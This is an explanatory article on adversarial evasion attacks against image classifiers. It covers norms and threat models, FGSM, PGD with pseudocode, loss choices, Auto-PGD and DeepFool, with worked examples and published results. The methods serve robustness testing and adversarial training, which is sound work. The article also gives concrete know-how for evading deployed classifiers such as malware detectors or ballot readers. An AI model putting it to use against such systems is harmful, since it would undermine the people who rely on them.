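# Gradient-based and surrogate-model attacks on image classifiers: how they work, what they cost and what they show

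## What does an attack on an image classifier search for?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and searches for a slightly altered copy that the classifier labels wrongly. The altered copy is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation, written δ. The perturbation can be too small for a person to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large photograph classifier give wrong labels by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

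Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion. The attacker changes only the input to a trained classifier. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem with its own defences.

### Pixels, logits and two gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide has d = 3hw of them (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the image is a vector x in [0,1]^d. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. The perturbed image x + δ must also stay inside [0,1]^d, since a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white.

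The network turns x into one raw score, or logit, for each of C classes, written f₁(x) to f_C(x). The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities. The loss L measures how badly the network did on an image whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y. It is about 0.1 when the network gives the right class a probability of 90% and 2.3 when it gives it 10%.

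Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights θ to lower this loss. It does so using the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, to change the pixel values so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, also computes the input gradient efficiently.

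### How small is small?

Researchers usually measure how much an image has been altered with an ℓp norm of the perturbation δ. Four such norms are in common use, and a change that is small under one can be large under another. The table applies them to two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image. One shifts all 3,072 components by 8/255, roughly 3% of the full range. The other changes a single component from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

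| Norm | What it measures | All components shifted by 8/255 | One component moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed components | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

The faint overall shift is about 32 times smaller than the single altered component under ℓ∞, but larger under the other three norms. A classifier can therefore resist attacks well under one norm and badly under another. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), which concerns classifiers that read ballots, gives this as a reason to test with six norm constraints rather than ℓ∞ alone. It leaves open which constraint works best for an attacker who has to print the result on paper.

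None of these norms captures what people see. A photograph shifted one pixel to the left looks the same, though most of its components may have changed. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, calls the norm ball (the set of all images within a given distance) a threat model and not a complete theory of perceptual similarity. The reasons for using norms anyway are mostly practical. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that the setting is "highly limited", but it is precise enough to test against. They think a classifier that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, but passing does not show that it would withstand those conditions.

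### The threat model

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation an attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. It is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues insist on stating these assumptions because a claim of robustness without them is either untestable or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one.

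An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label t. In some applications, only one kind of mistake helps the attacker. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants a malware detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program as malware.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) lists as the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients. A black-box attacker has none of these and can at most send in images and look at the outputs, or attack a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker can inspect. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also recognises gray-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the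 architecture but not the weights.

Full access is unrealistic for many deployed systems, and NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind. Researchers still test mainly in the white-box setting because it shows how the classifier performs against the strongest attacker. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on its design staying secret. If no adversarial example exists within the budget, an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't find one either.

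Untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255 are a common reference point. RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 models, has a leaderboard for this setting.

### Two ways to pose the search

Once the image, the norm and the goal are fixed, an attacker might try to solve either of two optimisation problems. Cinà, Rony and colleagues' *AttackBench*, which compares more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks into two families by which problem they try to solve.

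A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the worst input within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises L(x + δ, t), the loss computed as if t were the right answer.

A minimum-norm attack takes the wrong label as given and looks for the cheapest way to get it:

minimise ‖δ‖p over δ, subject to a changed label and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

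Let d(x) be the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation of x. An adversarial example exists within budget ε exactly when d(x) ≤ ε, and when d(x) is larger the classifier is locally robust at x for that budget. Solving the second problem, which gives d(x), therefore solves the first for every ε. An attacker can also approximate d(x) by solving the first problem repeatedly, halving ε after finding an adversarial example and raising it after finding none.

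This equivalence is imperfect because the fixed-budget problem maximises the loss, while the attacker wants a wrong label. With cross-entropy, a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Suppose there are ten classes, and the true one gets probability 0.30 while the other nine get about 0.08 each. The label is still right, and the loss is 1.20. If the true class instead gets 0.45 and one rival gets 0.50, the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. A search based only on the loss would rank the first image higher. Some attacks therefore use the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, which is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

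Both formulations go back to 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the online copy is from 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and followed the gradient of the classifier's score within it. Earlier work on evasion had covered only linear classifiers and a restricted class of others. Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues explained that the networks' score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled.

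They also altered a handwritten "3" so that a classifier read it as a "7". In one version of that experiment, they steered the search towards real sevens, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits, so it is not obvious that the classifier made a mistake. The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, which may not hold when the perturbation budget is large.

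Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They posed the minimum-norm problem with the ℓ2 norm and a chosen target label, and solved it approximately. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. The result was surprising because it had seemed safe to assume that a network that did well on new photographs would also do well on tiny variations of photographs it already got right.

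### Why not try every image?

Checking every permitted image instead of using optimisation would take far too long. Digital images usually store each component as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, a component can go up or down by at most 8 steps, which gives it up to 17 possible values (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255). Even a very small image, such as one from CIFAR-10, has 3,072 components, so there are up to 17^3072 candidates, or about 10^3780. A computer that checked a billion billion candidates per second would need around 10^3762 seconds.

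An attacker can look for perturbations by random sampling, but this works poorly. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with perturbations found by optimisation, using images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

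Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gap with a calculation on a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of n components, with weights of average size m. Moving each component by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by εmn, because every contribution is positive. For n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. If a coin toss picks each direction instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected change is then zero, and the typical change is around 1.7m for weights of similar size. With the same budget, choosing directions by the weights therefore has more than fifty times the effect of choosing them at random. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

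The input gradient supplies those directions. It has one entry per component, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that component slightly would raise or lower the loss. One forward pass through the network (computing the output) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give all 3,072 entries. Estimating them by changing one component at a time would take 3,073 forward passes. The gradient only describes the effect of a very small step. The loss may change differently further out, so a search that follows gradients can miss adversarial examples.

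### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Researchers summarise the results over a set of test images with two percentages, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels nine of ten unmodified images, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that the smallest perturbations that change the labels of those nine, measured in ℓ∞ norm and in units of 1/255, are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20. With a budget of 8/255, an ideal attacker succeeds on the first four. Five of the ten images keep their correct label, so robust accuracy at that budget is 50%. It is 70% at 4/255 and 10% at 16/255.

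The robustness curve plots these values against ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it as the share of images whose smallest label-changing perturbation is larger than ε. An image the classifier already gets wrong counts as needing a perturbation of size zero, so the curve begins at clean accuracy. They prefer the whole curve to a single point because two classifiers' curves can cross, and then which classifier looks better depends on the choice of ε.

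Real attacks do not always find the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output. If the attack misses the perturbation of size 7 and finds only one of size 11, the reported robust accuracy at 8/255 is 60% instead of 50%. On a given set of images, an attack can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it, because every adversarial example it finds is real.

### Why look for the worst case?

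Most changes to photographs, such as those caused by rain, blur and bad lighting, are not meant to fool a classifier. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) treats resistance to such changes as a separate property, corruption robustness. Worst-case search is a stricter test, and one reason to use it is that random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but an adversary deliberately looking for the failure might find it. The other reason is that some classifiers do have adversaries, as spam filters and malware detectors always have.

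Attacks are also an ingredient in the main defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and trains it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as one nested problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of max L(θ, x + δ, y) for allowed δ.

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the worst version of each image that the attack could find. Random noise is a poor substitute for the attack here too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made by a fast one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. Adversarial training with the same attack reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but training with random shifts of plus or minus 0.25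 on each pixel reduced it only to 86.2%.

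## How do gradient steps find an adversarial example within a fixed distance?

A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most without exceeding the budget ε. A network's loss is too complicated to maximise exactly, so gradient attacks replace it with a straight-line approximation, which is easy to maximise. Close to the image x,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

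where g is the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y).

### The fast gradient sign method

The ℓ∞ norm limits each component separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every component gives

δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

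Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves a component with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient, because the ℓ∞ norm limits each component separately. The ℓ2 norm limits all components jointly, so moving one further leaves less room for the others. The best step is then ε · g/‖g‖₂, which moves each component in proportion to its gradient, and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂. With either norm, the attacker then clips pixel values to the range [0, 1].

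For a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss more than the sign step. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and picks the class by its sign. With the true label y written as +1 or −1, the loss depends only on y(w·x + b) and rises as that quantity falls. The sign step lowers it by exactly ε‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation within the budget can. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign step on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

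In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at x may be poor a short distance away. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats networks as close enough to linear that this matters little. Networks built from piecewise-linear units divide the space of images into regions, and the output is exactly linear inside each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. It concludes that the linear explanation is false. That seems too strong, since a path can cross many boundaries while the gradient changes only slightly at each.

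A more direct test is to compare one full-sized step with several smaller ones, recomputing the gradient before each. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a standard photograph classifier, ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. One full-sized step fooled it on 49.2% of images, while ten steps of a tenth the size, each with a fresh gradient, fooled it on 99.6%. The linear approximation was therefore good enough to fool the classifier on about half the images. Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image, which a single gradient step from that image could not produce.

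Mądry and colleagues report that, when ε is large, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness against attacks with several steps.

### Projected gradient descent

The iterated sign method (I-FGSM) repeats the sign step T times with a step size of α = ε/T. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random starting point and usually takes larger steps. Their CIFAR-10 attack used steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Seven such steps total 14/255, which leaves the attack room to change direction. PGD increases the loss, and "descent" refers to minimizing the negative loss.

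The steps can add up to more than ε, so after each one the attacker brings the perturbation back within that limit, which is called projection. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, if the perturbation's length exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂. With ε = 0.25, for instance, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and shrinks to (0.15, 0.2).

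The attacker then clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Under ℓ∞, the two clips together give the nearest permitted image. Under ℓ2, the result is still permitted, because clipping only moves pixels back towards their original values, but another permitted image may be slightly nearer.

For the ℓ∞ norm, with K steps per run and R runs, the whole attack is:

```
repeat R times:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
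    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L at x + δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
        if the label of x + δ is not y:
            return x + δ
return "nothing found"
```

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the sign step with Adam, an optimiser used for training, on six adversarially trained models. Every attack they tried became weaker. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD reduced accuracy to 70.65% with sign steps but only to 72.26% with Adam. The paper describes only one setting for Adam, so more tuning might narrow the gap.

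### Two steps by hand

Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.97), with ε = 0.10 under the ℓ∞ norm and α = 0.06. The classifier has two classes, and the right logit minus the wrong one is

m = 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + h, where h = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.8).

The label is correct when m is positive. The term h is a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Cross-entropy here equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so raising the loss means lowering m. The search starts at x to keep the arithmetic short.

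At x, the sum x₁ + 3x₂ is 1.70, so h = 0 and m = 0.13. Raising any pixel lowers m, so the signs of the loss gradient are (+, +, +). The first step gives (0.56, 0.46, 1.03), and clipping brings the third pixel back to 1.00. Now x₁ + 3x₂ = 1.94, so h = 0.14 and m = 0.06, and the label is still right.

The unit h is now active, so raising x₂ increases m by 2 per unit instead of lowering it by 1. This makes the signs of the loss gradient (+, −, +). The second step gives (0.62, 0.40, 1.06). The first pixel has moved by 0.12, so projection returns it to 0.60, and clipping returns the third to 1.00. After these corrections, m = −0.10 and the label is wrong.

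| Point | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | m | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.630 | right |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.664 | right |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.744 | wrong |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.683 | right |
| FGSM | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.644 | right |

FGSM fails on this image. Its linear approximation predicts that the clipped step will lower m from 0.13 to −0.20, but h switches on during the step and m falls only to 0.10.

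The second PGD step finds an adversarial example, but the third loses it. After the second step, x₁ + 3x₂ is exactly 1.8, where software normally takes the slope of h to be zero, so the third step raises x₂ again and overshoots. An attack therefore has to stop at its first success, as the pseudocode does, or store the best point it has visited. Cinà and colleagues note that many existing implementations return only the last point.

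### Random starts and restarts

The loss usually has many local maxima within the allowed distance of the image, and where a run ends depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they reached were about as far apart as random points in the same region, yet their loss values were nearly equal. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher ones might exist.

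Restarts still helped, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label. On MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD. Twenty such runs from different starts reduced it to 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

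If a single run succeeds on a given image with probability q, then at least one of R independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. For q = 10% and twenty runs, that is 88%. If the search gets stuck from every starting point, q is zero and restarts don't help. The attacker then has to change the search itself, usually by changing the loss.

### Four losses to climb

Write f_y for the logit of the true class, f_k for the highest wrong logit, and p_y and p_k for the matching probabilities. Let f₍₁₎, f₍₂₎, f₍₃₎ be the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The common choices are then:

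| Loss | Formula | Gradient with respect to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | −(1 − p_y)∇f_y + the sum of pᵢ∇fᵢ over the wrong classes |
| Logit margin | f_k − f_y | ∇f_k − ∇f_y |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (f_k − f_y) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎) | [∇f_k − ∇f_y − DLR · (∇f₍₁₎ − ∇f₍₃₎)] / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎) |
| Probability margin | p_k − p_y | p_y∇(−log p_y) + p_k∇(log p_k) |

All of these losses except cross-entropy are positive exactly when the label is wrong. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one, as in the earlier ten-class example. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed this in a real attack with a budget of 8/255. One perturbed copy of an image was still classified correctly with a loss of 1.196, while another copy was misclassified with a loss of 1.057.

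Average loss can mislead in the same way when comparing models. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), two adversarially trained models had losses only 0.052 apart after twenty PGD steps, but their robust accuracies differed by nearly 60 percentage points. Part of this mismatch arises because the losses are for ε = 0.1 and the accuracies are for ε = 0.2.

### Why cross-entropy gradients vanish

Cross-entropy also has a numerical problem, because the weights in its gradient all shrink as p_y approaches 1. Suppose the logits are 10, 8 and 5, with the true class first. Then p_y is about 0.88, and the weight on ∇f_y, which is 1 − p_y, is about 0.12. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change which is highest, so every input keeps its predicted label, but the weight in this example falls to about two billionths.

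In exact arithmetic this would not hurt a sign step, which ignores the size of the gradient. But computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which round a probability that close to 1 to exactly 1, so the weight on ∇f_y becomes zero. After another multiplication by ten, the probabilities of the wrong classes are also too small to store. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, so PGD does not move from its starting point.

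*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Nearly every entry of the model's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and an attack using that loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, made PGD far more effective. An attack using a version of the DLR loss reduced robust accuracy to 41.16% without rescaling.

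DLR avoids the problem because it is scale-invariant. For example, it equals −2/5 both for logits of 10, 8 and 5 and for logits of 100, 80 and 50. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The logit margin changes with scale, but it contains no exponentials, so only an extreme rescaling would cause problems. The probability margin contains exponentials, and its gradient also vanishes as p_y approaches 1. Scale invariance doesn't help when a network's gradients are useless for some other reason, which is the wider problem of gradient masking.

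Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits first. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier loss called MIFPE. MIFPE divides the logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant, and then multiplies them by a factor T, which it sets to 1. Yu and colleagues derive a bound on the relative rounding error and choose T to minimise it. A larger T magnifies the gradient but also makes the classifier more confident, which shrinks the gradient, so the best T is neither very large nor very small. With two classes, the bound is smallest at T ≈ 1.28, where it is only about 3% lower than at T = 1.

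Cross-entropy can fail on ordinary models too. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* describes attacks on ballot classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. Robust accuracy should therefore be zero, but on one model an attack using cross-entropy did not reduce it to zero even after extensive tuning. The researchers switched to what they call a modified DLR loss. Their formula omits DLR's denominator, which leaves the logit margin.

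### Auto-PGD

PGD also needs a step size, and the best choice varies from model to model. With a fixed step, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a large number of iterations is little evidence that an attack was strong. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size automatically. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and the attack then proceeds as follows.

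1. It starts with a step size η of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move.
2. At each iteration it computes an ordinary projected step from the current point x⁽ᵏ⁾ to a candidate z. It then moves by 0.75(z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) and projects again. The second term is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move and steadies the search while the steps are large.
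3. It records the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve η. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
5. Whenever it halves η, it goes back to the best point found so far and continues from there.

The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. In a run of 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. This schedule lets the attack explore widely at first and refine its best candidate later. In the three-pixel example, returning to the best point with a smaller step would have helped at the third PGD step.

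Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes) on 43 models, giving every attack the same number of iterations and restarts. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where steps of 2ε worked best, probably because steps that large act as a kind of random search.

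The averages show how much each change contributes:

| Average robust accuracy over 43 models | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Adapting the step size lowered measured accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by more than 4 points. The loss therefore mattered more than the step rule, at least on these models, several of which had defences that happened to make cross-entropy attacks fail. In the most extreme case, a CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under one APGD run with cross-entropy but 0.49% under five runs with DLR.

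### Aiming at the likeliest wrong classes

An untargeted attack tends to move towards whichever wrong class looks nearest at the start. That class may be out of reach within the allowed distance even when another is reachable, and random restarts may keep leading to the same one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) proposed the MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. It divides a fixed number of restarts among the wrong classes, and each run maximises f_t − f_y for its own target class t. Any wrong label still counts as a success. In a small constructed example, two ordinary restarts succeeded 75% of the time, while two targeted runs always succeeded.

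Trying every wrong class would take 999 runs per image on the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore target only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They also change the denominator of DLR to f₍₁₎ − (f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)/2. With the old denominator, a correctly classified image whose target had the third-highest logit would have a constant loss of −1, so the gradient would be zero.

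Nine targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version of CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. The difference was 1.75 points on a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues and 12.48 on another defence. The targeted attack had nearly twice as many runs, which somewhat favours it in this comparison. The untargeted version usually did better on MNIST, but Croce and Hein chose the targeted one for AutoAttack, their widely used combination of four attacks.

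The result on the model from Mądry and colleagues is also relevant to their conjecture. The targeted attack reduced the model's robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.28%, so better use of gradients found more adversarial examples on that model, but not many more.

### How much does the loss alone change the result?

Xie and colleagues compared losses on 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, all adversarially trained. They kept the attack the same, with 100 steps, and changed only the function it climbed. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These are the robust accuracies under PGD for the first model they list in each collection:

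| Loss | CIFAR-10 (RWRN-70-16) | CIFAR-100 (WRN-70-16) | ImageNet (Swin-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 93.27% | 75.23% | 78.18% |
| Cross-entropy | 73.98% | 48.19% | 59.47% |
| DLR | 72.03% | 43.93% | 59.80% |
| Logit margin | 71.94% | 43.90% | 59.31% |
| Probability margin | 71.76% | 43.66% | 57.97% |
| MIFPE | 71.25% | 43.03% | 57.58% |

The probability margin is Xie and colleagues' own proposal. On the ImageNet models, it lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.22 points compared with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on each model. That average matches their APGD results, and with PGD it is about 1.3. The reduction is about half a point on CIFAR-100 and a quarter of a point on CIFAR-10, or about 25 of the 10,000 test images. An attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the lower figure is always closer to the true value.

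Xie and colleagues suggest that the probability margin's advantage grows with the number of classes because this loss uses every logit, while the logit margin uses two and DLR uses three. The results for cross-entropy, which also uses every logit, fit this explanation. With PGD, cross-entropy was the weakest of the older losses on all 18 CIFAR models, but it beat DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models.

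The 1.22-point difference from the "best earlier loss" comes from a comparison that leaves out MIFPE, which is older than the probability margin and gave lower robust accuracy with PGD on 28 of the 29 models. A method that switches between losses partway through a run also gave lower robust accuracy. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) had found that combining cross-entropy with the logit margin or with DLR lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 and 1.39 points on average compared with single-loss runs. It concluded that no single loss is reliable enough.

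The probability margin works best when the attack lowers p_y first. In Xie and colleagues' full method, the Probability Margin Attack, the first 25 of 100 steps only lower p_y, and the rest maximise p_k − p_y. This reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model in the table from 71.76% to 71.10%, slightly below the 71.15% from alternating losses. Liu and colleagues also want to maximise p_k − p_y, but they argue that doing so directly tends to trap the search in local maxima. Their attack therefore lowers p_y first, then pushes down competing wrong classes one at a time so that the leading wrong class can overtake the true class.

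Splitting a fixed number of steps among several restarts made the Probability Margin Attack weaker. On one CIFAR-10 model, a single run of 100 steps left robust accuracy at 67.72%, while five shorter runs totaling 100 steps left it at 68.18%.

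## How is the smallest label-changing perturbation found?

A minimum-norm attack searches for the point nearest the original image at which the label changes. This point lies on the decision boundary, where the correct class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. Several attacks on neural networks apply this formula repeatedly, each time treating the network as linear near the current point.

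### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin m at an image x is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. The gradient of m with respect to the pixels, w, is the same at every image. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, so the perturbed image reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −m.

As in the derivation of FGSM, a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞ and ε‖w‖₂ under ℓ2. Setting these equal to m gives distances of m/‖w‖₁ and m/‖w‖₂. Under ℓ1, it is best to change only the component whose weight has the largest absolute value, so the distance is m divided by that value.

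For instance, the three-pixel classifier from the PGD example, without its rectified linear unit h, has the margin m = 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃, so w = (−2, −1, −1). For the image (0.50, 0.40, 0.90), m = 0.20.

| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Nearest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.20/4 = 0.050 | (0.050, 0.050, 0.050) |
| ℓ2 | 0.20/√6 = 0.082 | (0.067, 0.033, 0.033) |
| ℓ1 | 0.20/2 = 0.100 | (0.100, 0, 0) |

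Each perturbation lowers m by exactly 0.20, and any further push in the same direction changes the label.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this calculation to networks. The attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest point on the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and moves towards the closest boundary, which requires a gradient for every class. The search often ends almost exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

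The next calculation restores the unit h = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.8) to the example and uses the ℓ∞ norm. At the original image h is zero, so the first step adds 0.05 to every pixel, as in the linear case. This makes h positive, and m falls only to 0.10. The gradient is now (−1, 2, −1). Its absolute values again add up to 4, so the second step changes each pixel by 0.10/4 = 0.025, raising the first and third and lowering the second. The total perturbation is then (0.075, 0.025, 0.075), and m is exactly zero. Multiplying this perturbation by 1.02 changes the label at a distance of 0.0765.

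DeepFool's perturbation is about 22% larger than necessary, because (0.0625, 0.0125, 0.0625) also reaches the boundary. Each step takes the shortest route towards the boundary from the current point, without trying to stay close to the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

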